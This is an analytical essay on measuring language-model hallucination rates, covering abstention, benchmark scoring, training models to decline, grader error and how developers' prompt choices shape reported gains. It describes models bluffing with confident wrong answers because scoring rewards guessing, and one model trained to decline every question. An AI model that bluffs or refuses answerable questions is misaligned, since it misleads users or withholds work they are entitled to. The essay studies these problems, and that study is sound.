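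Together, the experiments make it likely that users check less as errors fall, but none shows a drop in checking large enough to cancel the benefit of a 40% fall in errors. Complete cancellation seems most plausible where the only mistakes a model still makes are ones people don't notice.

### Evidence from real use

The court cases offer a rough test outside the laboratory. Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third, and 117 in the fourth by the time Robert interviewed him. He largely credits better models and tools for the decline. Lawyers don't seem to be using AI less. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates said they used it at work, up from 80% a year earlier. If use has grown and fewer invented cases are reaching judges, lawyers and litigants haven't cut back on checking enough to cancel the improvement.

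The counts for recent quarters may still grow as older cases are found. The 2026 figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from earlier years, but eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025) put the total at 690 in mid-December 2025. Charlotin probably found most of the other 254 later. Fear of fines may also have made lawyers check more, in which case better models account for only part of the improvement.

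The remaining errors could also be harder to spot. A judge can catch an invented case by searching for it and finding nothing, but someone has to read a real case to notice that it was misdescribed. *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations* (Keckley, 2026) reports the same decline in the second and third quarters and a legal scholar's warning that the risks of AI in litigation now extend beyond hallucinations.

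Scientific publishing offers evidence against this argument. Researchers tested 20 models released between 2024 and 2026 with prompts that had exposed 50 known quirks of language models, and found that the new ones almost never invent references. But Maxim Topaz, a medical AI researcher at Columbia University, said that fabricated references in scientific papers have increased since 2023, according to UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references*. He thought the cause was probably wider use of language models, including older ones. The analysis of the models wasn't peer reviewed, and fabricated references could have fallen recently while remaining above their 2023 level. Still, total harm depends on the number of answers as well as the harm per answer, so it can rise even when harm per answer falls.

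A developer could settle much of this with a randomised trial, giving some users the old model and others the new one, and telling half of each group their model's published hallucination rate. It could track clicks on sources to see whether users checked less, but the deciding measure would be how many wrong answers they acted on per thousand answers. If that number fell about as much as the error rate, users would be keeping the benefit of fewer errors, whereas if it stayed level, they would be losing that benefit by checking less.

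Researchers could take a random sample of court filings, check every citation, and record which AI tool, if any, each filer had used. Unlike Charlotin's database, the sample would include errors that no judge noticed.

### The sense in which the model would be safer

If the premises hold, a lower hallucination rate makes a model safer in the ordinary sense that better brakes make a car safer. Such claims are comparative and statistical. Some drivers with better brakes will still crash, and nobody can identify which drivers the brakes saved.

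Whether fewer errors mean less harm also depends on how people use the model. Better brakes save fewer lives if drivers respond by following the car in front more closely, and users may likewise check a more accurate model's answers less carefully. The effect may also differ between groups of users. Fewer errors on legal questions would protect litigants but would be little evidence that patients are safer. To support a claim of reduced harm, a developer would need to say which users it means, what they use the model for, and how often they are still harmed.

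## How the rates are calculated, and what declining to answer does to them

A published hallucination rate, like those on OpenAI's evaluations hub, may be a share of all questions or only of those the model tried to answer. If a model declined half the questions, a rate of 20% would mean 20 errors per 100 questions in the first case and 10 in the second. The best-known tests of factual recall use different denominators, and on all of them the result changes with how often a model declines.

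### Three tests of factual recall

OpenAI released SimpleQA in 2024. It has 4,326 short questions, such as which Dutch player scored in open play against Argentina at the 2022 men's World Cup. Each has a single undisputed answer that shouldn't change over time. To make the test hard, OpenAI required most questions to be ones that GPT-4o or GPT-3.5, two of its own models, got wrong. A model's error rate is therefore likely to be much higher on SimpleQA than on everyday questions.

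A language model compares each reply with the reference answer and marks it correct, incorrect or not attempted. For the football question, "Wout Weghorst" is correct and "Virgil van Dijk" is incorrect. A reply that names both players but expresses doubt about van Dijk is also incorrect, because OpenAI's marking rules count any contradiction of the reference answer as an error, even a hedged one. A reply that only suggests looking the match up counts as not attempted. Under these rules, "Perhaps 3 March, but I'm not sure" would be marked incorrect for the chemist's birthday.

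PersonQA is OpenAI's in-house test of public facts about people. OpenAI publishes each model's accuracy and hallucination rate. Outsiders can't run the test, so they have to work out from those two figures how often a model declined to answer.

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models from many developers, runs the third test. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the test's 6,000 questions, which are drawn from academic and industry sources and cover 42 topics in six domains, including health, law and software engineering. The model has to answer from memory, without searching the web.

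Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the announcement of the test, criticises earlier benchmarks for giving models a reason to attempt every question. AA-Omniscience therefore takes a point away for each wrong answer. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version, the company calculates three results:

- accuracy = correct answers ÷ all questions
- hallucination rate = incorrect answers ÷ (incorrect answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)
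- net score = 100 × (correct answers − incorrect answers) ÷ all questions

The net score runs from −100 to 100, and 0 means the model was wrong as often as it was right. Artificial Analysis used to call this score the Omniscience Index.

The company made 600 of the original questions public so that developers could test their own models. Scores on the public and private questions are nearly identical, with an average difference of 0.2 points across 86 models when version 1.1 came out in October 2026. That version leaves out questions that had become too easy, so most models score lower on it than they did before.

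### What the errors are a share of

Suppose two models each face the same 100 questions. Model A answers nearly all of them, while model B declines half.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 70 | 30 |
| Wrong | 25 | 20 |
| Abstentions | 5 | 50 |
| Wrong out of all questions | 25% | 20% |
| Wrong out of those attempted | 26.3% | 40% |
| Wrong out of those not answered correctly | 83.3% | 28.6% |
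| Net score | 45 | 10 |

Each of the three percentages could appear in a system card as "the hallucination rate". Model B has a lower rate than Model A when errors are counted as a share of all questions, and a much lower rate under the AA-Omniscience definition. But 40% of the answers B gives are wrong, compared with about 26% of A's.

The share of all questions answered falsely shows how many false statements a person would receive after asking all 100. Of the three rates, it is the closest to the previous section's harm argument, which was about the number of errors that got past users. But it counts an abstention as harmless, and whether that is true depends on what the user does next. Someone who gets "I don't know" to a question about a medicine may ring a pharmacist or guess.

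The share of attempted questions that a model answers wrongly is the useful rate for someone who already has an answer, because it is the chance that the answer is wrong. Someone deciding whether to check a legal citation would want this rate, and A clearly does better on it.

The AA-Omniscience hallucination rate is the share of the questions a model failed to answer correctly on which it gave a wrong answer rather than declining. Model A failed on 30 questions and gave a wrong answer to 25 of them, while B failed on 70 and gave a wrong answer to 20. This is a reasonable measure of bluffing, but it can rise when a model learns more. Suppose B learned the answers to 40 of the questions it used to decline and still got the same 20 wrong. It would then have 70 right answers, 20 wrong answers and 10 abstentions, and its hallucination rate would rise from 28.6% to 66.7%.

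A model that never abstains also scores 100% on this rate, whether it gets one question wrong or ninety-nine, because all of its failures are wrong answers. A developer could therefore greatly improve such a model's knowledge without changing its rate.

A model can also make fewer errors by answering fewer questions, so a hallucination rate means little without the accuracy next to it. Given both figures and the denominator, a reader can work out how many questions the model got right, got wrong and left unanswered.

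### Why guessing pays on most tests

On a test that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for any other reply, guessing can't lower a model's score. If it has a 10% chance of being right, a guess is worth 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" is worth nothing. Kalai and colleagues prove that, whatever probabilities a model assigns to the possible answers, abstaining never has the highest expected score. Web search doesn't remove this incentive to guess, because when a search fails, the model still has to choose between guessing and getting no points.

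Kalai and colleagues think that this is why hallucinations survive the later stages of training, even though developers try to remove them. Companies want their models to do well on popular benchmarks. Of the ten benchmarks the paper examines, nine score replies as right or wrong and give nothing for "I don't know". They include GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and SWE-bench, in which models repair faults in software. The exception is WildBench, where a language model marks replies from 1 to 10, but even there "I don't know" may get a lower mark than a reply of fair quality that contains hallucinations.

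If this is correct, adding another hallucination test won't help much while the main benchmarks still reward guessing. The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but the claim that this scoring causes models to guess more is less certain, because Kalai and colleagues didn't train the same model under two scoring systems and compare how often it guessed.

They propose writing a confidence threshold, t, into the instructions for each question. The model should answer only if it is more than t confident. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. For a model with probability p of being right, the expected score from answering is:

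p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This equals zero when p = t. Answering is worth more than abstaining when confidence is above t, and less when it is below.

A model that is 60% confident of an answer should give it when t = 0.5, because an error loses 1 point and answering scores 0.6 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.2 points on average. It should abstain when t = 0.75, because an error then loses 3 points and answering scores 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points on average. (Kalai and colleagues print a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, but their formula gives 3. The model should abstain in either case.) Setting t to 0 removes the penalty and leaves ordinary right-or-wrong scoring.

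India's JEE, an entrance exam for engineering colleges, deducts marks for wrong answers, as the American SAT used to. Candidates know the penalty in advance, and Kalai and colleagues want it stated in the instructions given to models too. Without a stated threshold, the ranking of a model that guesses and one that declines when unsure depends on a penalty that was not in their instructions.

Whether model A or model B scores higher depends on the penalty for an error. If each error loses 1 point, A scores 45 and B scores 10. At 3 points, A scores −5 and B scores −30. At 9 points, which corresponds to t = 0.9, A scores −155 and B scores −150. The two tie at 8 points, so A is the better choice unless a wrong answer does more than eight times as much harm as a right answer does good. This comparison assumes that both models would behave the same way whatever the penalty, but a model that responded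 properly to a stated threshold would decline more questions as the penalty rose.

The net score in AA-Omniscience has a penalty of 1, so it rewards answering at any confidence above 50%. SimpleQA is more lenient towards guessing. Its summary figure is the F-score, which combines accuracy over all questions with accuracy over attempted ones. If c answers are correct, i are incorrect and the model declined n questions, the F-score is:

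2c ÷ (2c + 2i + n)

Replacing an abstention with a guess adds 1 to the bottom of this fraction, and 2 to the top if the guess is right. A guess therefore raises the expected score whenever its chance of being right is more than half the current F-score. Model B has an F-score of 40%, so guessing would raise its expected score whenever it had a better than one-in-five chance of being right. A developer that tuned B to raise its F-score would get a model that made many more errors.

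No single penalty for errors is right for every use. Kalai and colleagues accept that the penalty should ideally reflect the harm an error does in practice, but reject this as unworkable because the harm depends on the question, the product and the user. Their thresholds are somewhat arbitrary but visible to everyone.

### OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini

In April 2025, OpenAI released two models, o3 and o4-mini, that work through a problem at length before they answer. They were better than the older o1 at many tasks, and newer models have long since replaced them. But they had higher hallucination rates on PersonQA, which surprised people who expected hallucinations to decline as models improved. OpenAI's system card for the two models gave these figures:

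| PersonQA | o1 | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 47% | 59% | 36% |
| Hallucination rate | 16% | 33% | 48% |

OpenAI thought the o4-mini result was to be expected, because smaller models know less about the world and tend to hallucinate more. It attributed the o3 result to the model making more claims overall, both accurate and inaccurate. It added that finding the cause would take more research.

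The figures support this explanation, since they imply that o3 attempted many more of the questions than o1. If both rows are shares of all questions, o1 neither answered correctly nor hallucinated on 37% of them, compared with 8% for o3. OpenAI's description of PersonQA mentions accuracy on attempted answers, so the hallucination rate might instead be a share of those. In that case, o1 attempted about 56% of the questions and o3 about 88%.

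If the figures are shares of all questions, o3 got 12 more questions right than o1 in every 100 and 17 more wrong, so its extra answers were wrong more often than right. On the AA-Omniscience net score, o1 would do slightly better, with 31 points to o3's 26. A user would have been better off with o3 only if a wrong answer did less than about 0.7 times as much harm as a right answer did good.

By contrast, o4-mini answered more questions than o1 but got fewer right, so a greater willingness to answer can't account for all of its higher rate. Its results also show that the AA-Omniscience denominator, the number of questions a model didn't answer correctly, can be misleading. On PersonQA, o4-mini got fewer questions right and more wrong than o3, yet its rate with that denominator would have been 75%, against about 80% for o3.

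On SimpleQA, o1 had an accuracy of 47% and a hallucination rate of 44%. o3 had 49% and 51%, which add up to 100%, so it declined almost no questions. Its accuracy was 2 points higher than o1's, and its hallucination rate was 7 points higher. On both tests, o3 appears more reliable than o1 if judged only by accuracy, and less reliable if judged only by hallucination rate.

### Training models to decline

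If scoring rules encourage guessing, training a model with a different rule should make it guess less. Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, tested this on two small models, IBM's Granite-3.3-2B and Alibaba's Qwen-3-4B. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program scores a model's replies and training makes high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. A right answer scored 1, a wrong one scored −1, and the researchers varied the score for "I don't know".

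The questions came from medical entrance exams. Each had four possible answers, to which Jha and colleagues added "I don't know" as a fifth option. These are the results for Qwen, where the percentages don't always add up to 100:

| Score for "I don't know" | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 65.4% | 27.3% | 7.3% |
| −0.5 | 60.6% | 39.3% | 0.0% |
| −0.25 | 60.0% | 33.3% | 6.5% |
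| 0 | 55.7% | 27.0% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 48.0% | 10.3% | 41.0% |

The scoring explains much of this pattern. If r is the score for abstaining, a model scores higher on average by answering when its chance of being right is above (1 + r)/2. With r = 0.3, that threshold is 65%. With r = −0.5, it is 25%, the chance of guessing correctly among four options, so the model had no reason to abstain and never did.

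The highest reward for abstaining cut wrong answers from 27.3% to 10.3%, but right answers also fell, from 65.4% to 48.0%. The model lost roughly one right answer for each error it avoided. Its net score barely changed, from 38.1 to 37.7, while its hallucination rate on the AA-Omniscience definition dropped from 79% to 20%. A company could truthfully advertise that drop in the hallucination rate as a huge improvement. Whether users were better off would depend on how much worse an error is than an abstention.

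When the model did answer, however, it was wrong about 18% of the time, down from 29%, so it had learned to decline some of the questions it was likely to get wrong. With a milder reward, a score of 0 for abstaining, Qwen made about as many errors as before the training, and its share of correct answers fell by almost ten percentage points. Jha and colleagues conclude that moderate rewards reduce errors without severe loss of accuracy, which overstates these results. Their test set had only about 100 questions, so each percentage could easily be off by several points.

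Granite was more sensitive to the score for abstaining. It declined 78% of the questions when that score was 0 and all of them when it was 0.3. Its hallucination rate was then zero, but it was useless because it answered no questions.

The trade between errors and right answers can be more favourable. On a set of mathematics problems without multiple-choice options, Granite initially got 46% right and 54% wrong, and almost never abstained. Jha and colleagues first trained it on examples in which a random 30% of the answers had been replaced with "I don't know", then applied reinforcement learning. Granite ended up with 35% right, 26% wrong and 39% declined, which meant 28 fewer errors and 11 fewer right answers per 100 problems. When they skipped the first step, Granite never learned to abstain, because it hardly ever produced an "I don't know" for the training to reward. It did become better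 at maths, however, solving 66% of the problems and so reducing its errors to 34%.

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) uses a different reward. A program searches the web for documents relevant to the model's reply, and another language model checks the reply against them. The reply scores 0 if the documents contradict anything in it, even one detail in a long biography, and 1 otherwise.

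An "I don't know" doesn't contradict anything, so on this rule alone the safest course would be to decline every question. But the training also penalises the model for drifting too far from how it behaved before, which helps preserve the correct answers it already gave. Chen and colleagues also stopped training if the model's score on any of their tests of general ability dropped by more than 10%.

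The paper tested the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 on two sets of short questions, with instructions to say "I don't know" when it was uncertain. Wrong answers fell from 60.6% to 27.6% of the total. The paper's summary gives the reductions as 44.4% on PopQA, a set of factual questions, and 21.7% on GPQA. These look like percentage points, since their average matches the overall fall of 33 points. In longer writing, the share of claims that were false fell by 39%, and the number of correct claims stayed nearly the same.

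Chen and colleagues report that their method did little harm to the model's other skills. The model's score on a test of following instructions dropped by 1.4%, compared with 22.8% for a rival method that gave partial credit for partly accurate replies. The model also kept its accuracy on the short questions when told to make its best guess, which shows it hadn't forgotten the answers. Users might still not receive those answers, because the model may decline the same questions when it has the choice. Chen and colleagues say that accuracy mostly holds up in that case too, so the loss seems to have been smaller than Qwen's in the medical experiment.

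Both experiments used models far smaller than those behind ChatGPT or Claude, and the tradeoff between reducing hallucinations and keeping correct answers could be quite different in larger models. But they show that training can greatly change how often a model declines to answer, and that a lower hallucination rate may come with a large loss of correct answers or hardly any.

### How a model comes to answer or decline

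A model that guesses might have no internal sign that it lacks the answer, or it might have one and answer anyway. To find out which happens, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked inside ten models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. They mixed questions that the models could answer with three other kinds: questions with no definitive answer, questions about a passage that didn't contain the answer, and multi-step questions with a necessary document removed.

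Before a language model writes anything, it assigns a score to every possible opening for its reply. Nguyen and colleagues took the highest score for an opening that leads to an abstention, such as "Don't know" or "Insufficient evidence", and subtracted it from the highest score for any other opening. They call the difference the commit-abstain margin. If it is positive, the model is inclined to answer. The margin matched what the model then did 97.6% of the time.

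When an answerable question was paired with an unanswerable one, the margin was lower for the unanswerable question about 81% of the time on average, compared with 50% by chance. The models therefore contained some information about which questions they couldn't answer. But the margin was still positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for the best model to 41% for the worst.

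To find where this inclination comes from, the researchers gave each of a model's internal components an adjustable gate that could reduce its output. They then trained the gates to widen the gap between answerable and unanswerable questions, while also pushing all of them to open or all of them to close. Most gates moved in the direction they were pushed, and the components whose gates didn't were the ones that mattered to the decision. These made up about 5% of the total in the typical model.

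These components were consistently arranged, with some in the network's earlier layers building up a tendency to answer and others in later layers pushing back towards abstaining, often too weakly to reverse it. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that this kind of hallucination is a failure of control rather than of knowledge.

Even when the researchers amplified the components that favour abstaining a thousandfold, the models still answered most of the unanswerable questions they had answered before. The researchers succeeded instead with a small separate program that read the activity of all these components and decided whether the model should answer. Its decisions were right 12.2 percentage points more often than the model's own, and it wrongly declined answerable questions 2.5 times less often.

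That last result is encouraging because it suggests a developer could reduce errors without making a model decline more of the questions it can answer. But the questions are not much like those in SimpleQA. When a document is missing, the prompt contains some evidence of that. Nothing in a question about an obscure chemist's birthday shows whether the model ever learned the date, so the signs that it doesn't know could be fainter.

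### Claude Mythos 5.1

Anthropic's September 2026 results for Claude Mythos 5.1 show the same trade-off in a much more capable model. On the public AA-Omniscience questions, Mythos 5.1 got a net score of 0.57, which would be 57 on Artificial Analysis' scale. This was slightly below the previous model, Claude Mythos 5 (within the margin of error), and above every other Claude model.

Mythos 5.1 had a similar net score to Mythos 5, but it abstained less often and gave both more correct and more incorrect answers. The additional errors must therefore have roughly matched the additional correct answers.

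All three hallucination rates would therefore have gone up. The number of errors rose, while the total number of questions stayed the same and the number not answered correctly fell. The share of attempted answers that were wrong must also have risen. A net score of 57 allows at most 21.5 errors per 100 questions, so most of the model's answers were right, and adding a batch in which about half were wrong would increase the share of wrong answers, even though the model's accuracy across all questions improved. Anthropic could have described the same results as an increase in hallucinations or an increase in knowledge, and its summary mentions both.

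Input hallucinations, by contrast, fell. In an automated audit of about 4,100 test investigations per model, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 made false statements about files, tool results or earlier messages significantly less often than previous models. A single hallucination rate for Mythos 5.1 would have averaged a rise and a fall. The card also reports how the model behaves under pressure to say things it knows to be false, which tests honesty rather than recall.

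### AA-Omniscience standings in November 2026

When Artificial Analysis launched the test in November 2025, only three models got more questions right than wrong. Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score, Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, and Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate, listed as both 28% and 26% in the announcement. According to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, Google's Gemini 3 Pro soon took the lead with 13 points, mainly because it was much more accurate than the others.

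The best models have improved a good deal since then, although version 1.1 of the test is harder. Artificial Analysis listed these leaders at the start of November 2026. "Max" and "xhigh" are settings that let a model do more work before it answers.

| Measure | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net score | Gemini 4 Carbon, 54 | Claude Opus 5.5 (max), 48 | Claude Fable 5.1 (max), 46 |
| Accuracy | Claude Fable 5.1 (max), 68% | Claude Fable 5.1 (xhigh), 67% | Claude Opus 5.5 (xhigh), 66% |
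| Hallucination rate | Gemini 4 Argon, 4% | Gemini 4 Carbon, 11% | Command A+, 14% |

OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, which thezvi compares in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Fable 5.1's score of 46 is lower than the 57 Anthropic measured for Mythos 5.1, which has the same weights. One likely reason is that Anthropic ran its test before Artificial Analysis removed the easy questions.

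A different model leads on each measure, and the measures are easy to confuse. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) called Carbon the model least likely to hallucinate because of its net score, but on the hallucination rate itself Carbon was second to Argon, another Google model. Despite its low hallucination rate of 4%, Argon answered no more than about 48% of the questions correctly. This follows from that rate and its net score, which can't have been above 46, or Argon would have been among the first three.

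We can reconstruct the leading models' results from the published figures. Per 100 questions, Gemini 4 Carbon must have got about 59 right and 5 wrong, and left the other 37 or so unanswered or only partly answered. Claude Fable 5.1 got 68 right and 22 wrong, which leaves about 10. Fable gives more correct answers, either because it has more knowledge or because it declines less often, but it also makes over four times as many errors. Its hallucination rate on the AA-Omniscience definition is roughly 69%, against Carbon's 11%, so the rate exaggerates the already large gap in errors.

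The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a combined score for general ability, includes both measures. In version 5.0, accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10% of the index and avoiding hallucinations makes up 5%, according to Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning. Indiscriminate guessing isn't worthwhile even though accuracy gets twice the weight. If model B guessed on all 50 of the questions it had declined, its hallucination rate would rise to 100%, which would lower its index score by about 3.6 points. It would need to get 36 of the 50 guesses right to make up for that.

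The choice between Carbon and Fable again depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Per 100 questions, Fable gives about 9 more right answers than Carbon and 17 more wrong ones, so it is the better source only if a wrong answer does at most about half as much harm as a right answer does good. That might be true for someone collecting leads to check later, but hardly for a patient asking about a dose.

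## How the choice of prompts and graders changes the result

SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience come with an answer key, so grading a reply mostly means comparing it with the key. Most people use ChatGPT differently. They ask how to contest a parking fine or whether two medicines interact, and they get several paragraphs with no answer key. OpenAI now draws its main hallucination figures from conversations like these. The results are closer to real use, but they depend on which conversations OpenAI picks and how well another language model, grading the replies, spots the mistakes.

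### How OpenAI's test works

The test has four steps:

1. OpenAI picks a set of prompts, mostly from conversations people have had with ChatGPT.
2. The new model writes a reply to each, and so does an older model for comparison.
3. The grader, a language model with web access, looks for factual errors in the replies.
4. OpenAI reports the share of claims that contain an error (the *claim-level rate*) and the share of replies that contain at least one (the *response-level rate*).

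Suppose a model writes two replies of eight claims each and gets one claim wrong. Its claim-level rate is 1 in 16, or about 6%, but its response-level rate is 50%.

OpenAI gave its fullest description of the method in the GPT-5 card. The grader sorted errors into major and minor ones. The claim-level rate counted both kinds, whereas the response-level rate counted only replies with a major error. A chart in the card, OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, gives the results for two new models and the two they replaced:

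| | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking | GPT-4o | GPT-5 Main |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims with any error | 12.7% | 4.5% | 12.9% | 9.6% |
| Replies with a major error | 22.0% | 4.8% | 20.6% | 11.6% |
| Correct claims per reply | 7.7 | 7.2 | 6.8 | 5.9 |

In the GPT-5.5 Instant card, OpenAI defines the response-level rate as the share of replies with at least one factual error and doesn't limit it to major errors. The response-level rates in the two cards might therefore measure different things.

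### Which conversations OpenAI picks

OpenAI chose all three prompt sets in the GPT-5.5 Instant card to show where the model is most likely to hallucinate. The main set is fact-heavy conversations, and the other two are conversations flagged by users and high-stakes questions. OpenAI warns that the rates "do not reflect production prevalence", so they don't measure how often ChatGPT makes mistakes in ordinary use.

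Hard tests produce enough errors to compare models. If a model made one error in every 1,000 everyday replies, a test of 1,000 replies would find about one, too few to show whether the next model is any better. But the rates from a hard test describe only that test, and even the size of an improvement depends on the prompts, so a company could truthfully advertise a larger or smaller improvement by choosing which result to quote. OpenAI said at launch that GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on the medical, legal and financial questions, and 37.3% fewer on the conversations that users had flagged. For GPT-5.6 Luna, the smaller model in the August 2026 update, OpenAI reports that error rates fell by over 60% on the high-stakes questions and by roughly 30% on the other two sets.

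The spread is even wider for o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, which OpenAI compared on several tests. On SimpleQA, without web access, the hallucination rate fell from 46% to 40%, a reduction of 13%. On ChatGPT conversations, the claim-level rate fell by 65% and the response-level rate by 78%. OpenAI also used two public sets of prompts. LongFact asks for detailed answers about particular things or broad concepts, and FActScore asks for biographies of notable people. On these prompts, GPT-5 Thinking made more than 80% fewer errors than o3.

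The figure for the older model can change too. In April 2025, OpenAI reported a hallucination rate of 51% for o3 on SimpleQA. Four months later, the GPT-5 system card listed 46%. OpenAI says it tests the latest versions of its older models, so their scores may differ slightly from those at launch. Against o3's launch figure, GPT-5 Thinking's reduction would have been 22% instead of 13%.

A developer can also choose which older model to compare against. According to Aigazine's summary of the GPT-5.2 card, the response-level hallucination rate was 7.3% for GPT-5 Thinking, 8.8% for GPT-5.1 Thinking and 5.8% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. The newest model's rate was 34% lower than GPT-5.1's but only 21% lower than GPT-5's, because GPT-5.1 had done worse than GPT-5.

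The same summary gives GPT-5 Thinking a claim-level rate of 1.1%. The model's own card reports a claim-level rate of 4.5% and a response-level rate of 4.8%. Between the two cards, the claim-level rate fell by three-quarters and the response-level rate rose by half, although the model was nominally the same. OpenAI must have changed the prompts, the grader, the definition of an error or the model itself.

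For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI used only conversations that users had flagged. It stopped using the claim-level rate and measured how often the model made any error and how often it repeated the error the user had reported. OpenAI found that Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol most when the models had very little time to reason, so the size of the gain depends on the settings as well as the prompts.

For its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI estimated how GPT-5.6 Sol would behave in ordinary use. It took a random sample of past ChatGPT conversations from users who allow this, had the model write a new final reply to each, and labelled the replies automatically. It estimated, for example, that 8.6 of every 100,000 replies would break its policy on harassment. To check the method, OpenAI applied it to the older GPT-5.5 and found that the estimates typically differed from that model's actual behavior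 by a factor of about 1.2.

OpenAI used these simulations to look for forbidden content and misaligned behaviour. The hallucination chapter of the same card covers only conversations that users flagged. Fact-checking every claim in a random sample would presumably take more work than looking for broken rules, but it would give the figure most readers probably think they are getting.

### Tests built from an older model's failures

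A test made of past failures can make a new model look better than it is. Suppose two equally good models each get 100 out of 1,000 questions wrong, but only 50 of those questions are the same. If a developer builds a test from the 100 questions the older model got wrong, the older model will fail all 100 again, while the newer one will fail only 50.

Both models give the same number of wrong answers to the full 1,000 questions, but the test shows a 50% reduction in errors because the developer left out the questions on which the newer model made its other 50 mistakes. If the developer had built the test from the newer model's failures instead, the older model would have appeared to make half as many errors.

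Luck can add to the effect. A language model may answer the same question differently on another attempt, so some of the older model's failures would not happen again. If the developer counted the original failures as the older model's score, its error rate would be 100%, because the questions were chosen for those failures. Having the older model answer again removes this part of the bias, but not the part shown in the illustration.

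How much this matters for Astra depends on which models made the flagged errors. OpenAI says only that they came from its "prior models". If most came from GPT-5.6 Sol, the comparison between Sol and Astra favours Astra, but if they came from older models, neither has a built-in disadvantage. This bias especially affects the measure of repeated errors, because the model that has already made a particular mistake is the most likely to make it again.

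OpenAI acknowledges a similar effect elsewhere in the Astra card. GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on a fixed set of jailbreaks, and OpenAI writes that this was to be expected because the prompts were designed to defeat earlier models. In the hallucination chapter, OpenAI warns that error rates will be much higher than in ordinary use, but not that the choice of conversations may favour the newer model.

Tests on three prompt sets suggest that prompt selection isn't the main reason for OpenAI's improvements. The August version of GPT-5.6 Sol cut error rates by roughly 60% on all three sets, including the main one, which OpenAI didn't build from reported errors. GPT-5.5 Instant improved less on the flagged conversations than on the high-stakes questions, whereas a strong selection effect would tend to produce the opposite.

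Another weakness of flagged conversations is that they contain only errors somebody noticed. A user who knows the subject may report a wrong date, but someone who asks about drug interactions may not report an invented one because they can't recognise it. A model could improve a good deal on the errors users notice and hardly at all on the ones they miss.

### Longer replies contain more errors

The response-level rate depends on how much a model writes. If each claim has the same chance *e* of being wrong, and errors are independent, the chance that a reply of *n* claims contains at least one is:

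1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

Suppose 1% of a model's claims are wrong, independently of one another. A reply with ten claims then has a 9.6% chance of containing an error, and a reply with five has a 4.9% chance. A developer could roughly halve the share of replies that contain an error by training the model to write half as much, even though each claim would be as likely to be wrong as before. The effect is probably smaller in practice because errors cluster. For example, a model that confuses two people with the same name will get several claims wrong at once.

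The claim-level hallucination rate, the share of claims that are wrong, can fall without the model making fewer errors. A reply with one wrong claim out of five has a rate of 20%. If the model adds five obvious truths, the rate falls to 10%, but the user still reads the same false claim.

OpenAI's chart for GPT-5 includes the number of correct claims per reply. Combining this with the claim-level rate gives about 7.8 claims per reply for GPT-4o and 6.5 for GPT-5 Main. If GPT-4o had also made 6.5 claims per reply, with major errors as common per claim as before, its response-level rate would have fallen from 20.6% to about 17.5%. GPT-5 Main's rate was 11.6%, so making fewer claims per reply accounts for about a third of the improvement.

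GPT-5 Thinking also made fewer claims than o3, but most of the drop was in false claims. Correct claims fell from 7.7 to 7.2 per reply, while false ones fell by more than two-thirds, from about 1.1 to 0.3.

Response length also makes the results for GPT-5.5 Instant harder to interpret. DataNorth's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 Instant* reports that the model uses roughly 30% fewer words than GPT-5.3 Instant. "52.5% fewer hallucinated claims" could refer to the number of wrong claims or to their share of all claims. If it refers to the number, and the model also made 30% fewer claims, the share fell by only 32%. The system card reports shares, so the figure more likely refers to the share, which is the more favourable reading.

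Its replies were longer on health questions, averaging 1,922 characters on HealthBench, up from 1,724. Longer replies have more chances to contain errors. OpenAI describes an adjustment for length on HealthBench but none for its hallucination rates.

### Mistakes by the grader

A grader can miss false claims, and it can flag true ones. The second kind of mistake matters more than one might expect, because a good model makes far more true claims than false ones. As an illustration, take a grader that catches 80% of false claims and wrongly flags 1% of true ones, and give it 100,000 claims from each of two models:

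| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| False claims | 1,000 | 500 |
| False claims the grader catches | 800 | 400 |
| True claims the grader flags | 990 | 995 |
| Total flagged | 1,790 | 1,395 |
| True error rate | 1% | 0.5% |
| Reported error rate | 1.79% | 1.40% |

The newer model makes half as many errors, but the reported error rate is only 22% lower because more than half the claims the grader flags are true. Even a model that made no errors would have a reported error rate of 1%.

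A grader like this understates progress, so OpenAI's real improvements could be larger than the published ones. But if a new model's errors are harder to spot, the grader will miss more of them, which can overstate progress. Suppose the newer model in the illustration still got 1% of its claims wrong, but the grader caught only 60% of those errors. The reported rate would fall by 11%, from 1.79% to 1.59%, with no change in the true rate.

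A reader who knew how often the grader made each kind of mistake could correct for both:

true rate = (reported rate − share of true claims flagged) ÷ (share of false claims caught − share of true claims flagged)

For the older model, this gives (1.79% − 1%) ÷ (80% − 1%) = 1%, which is correct.

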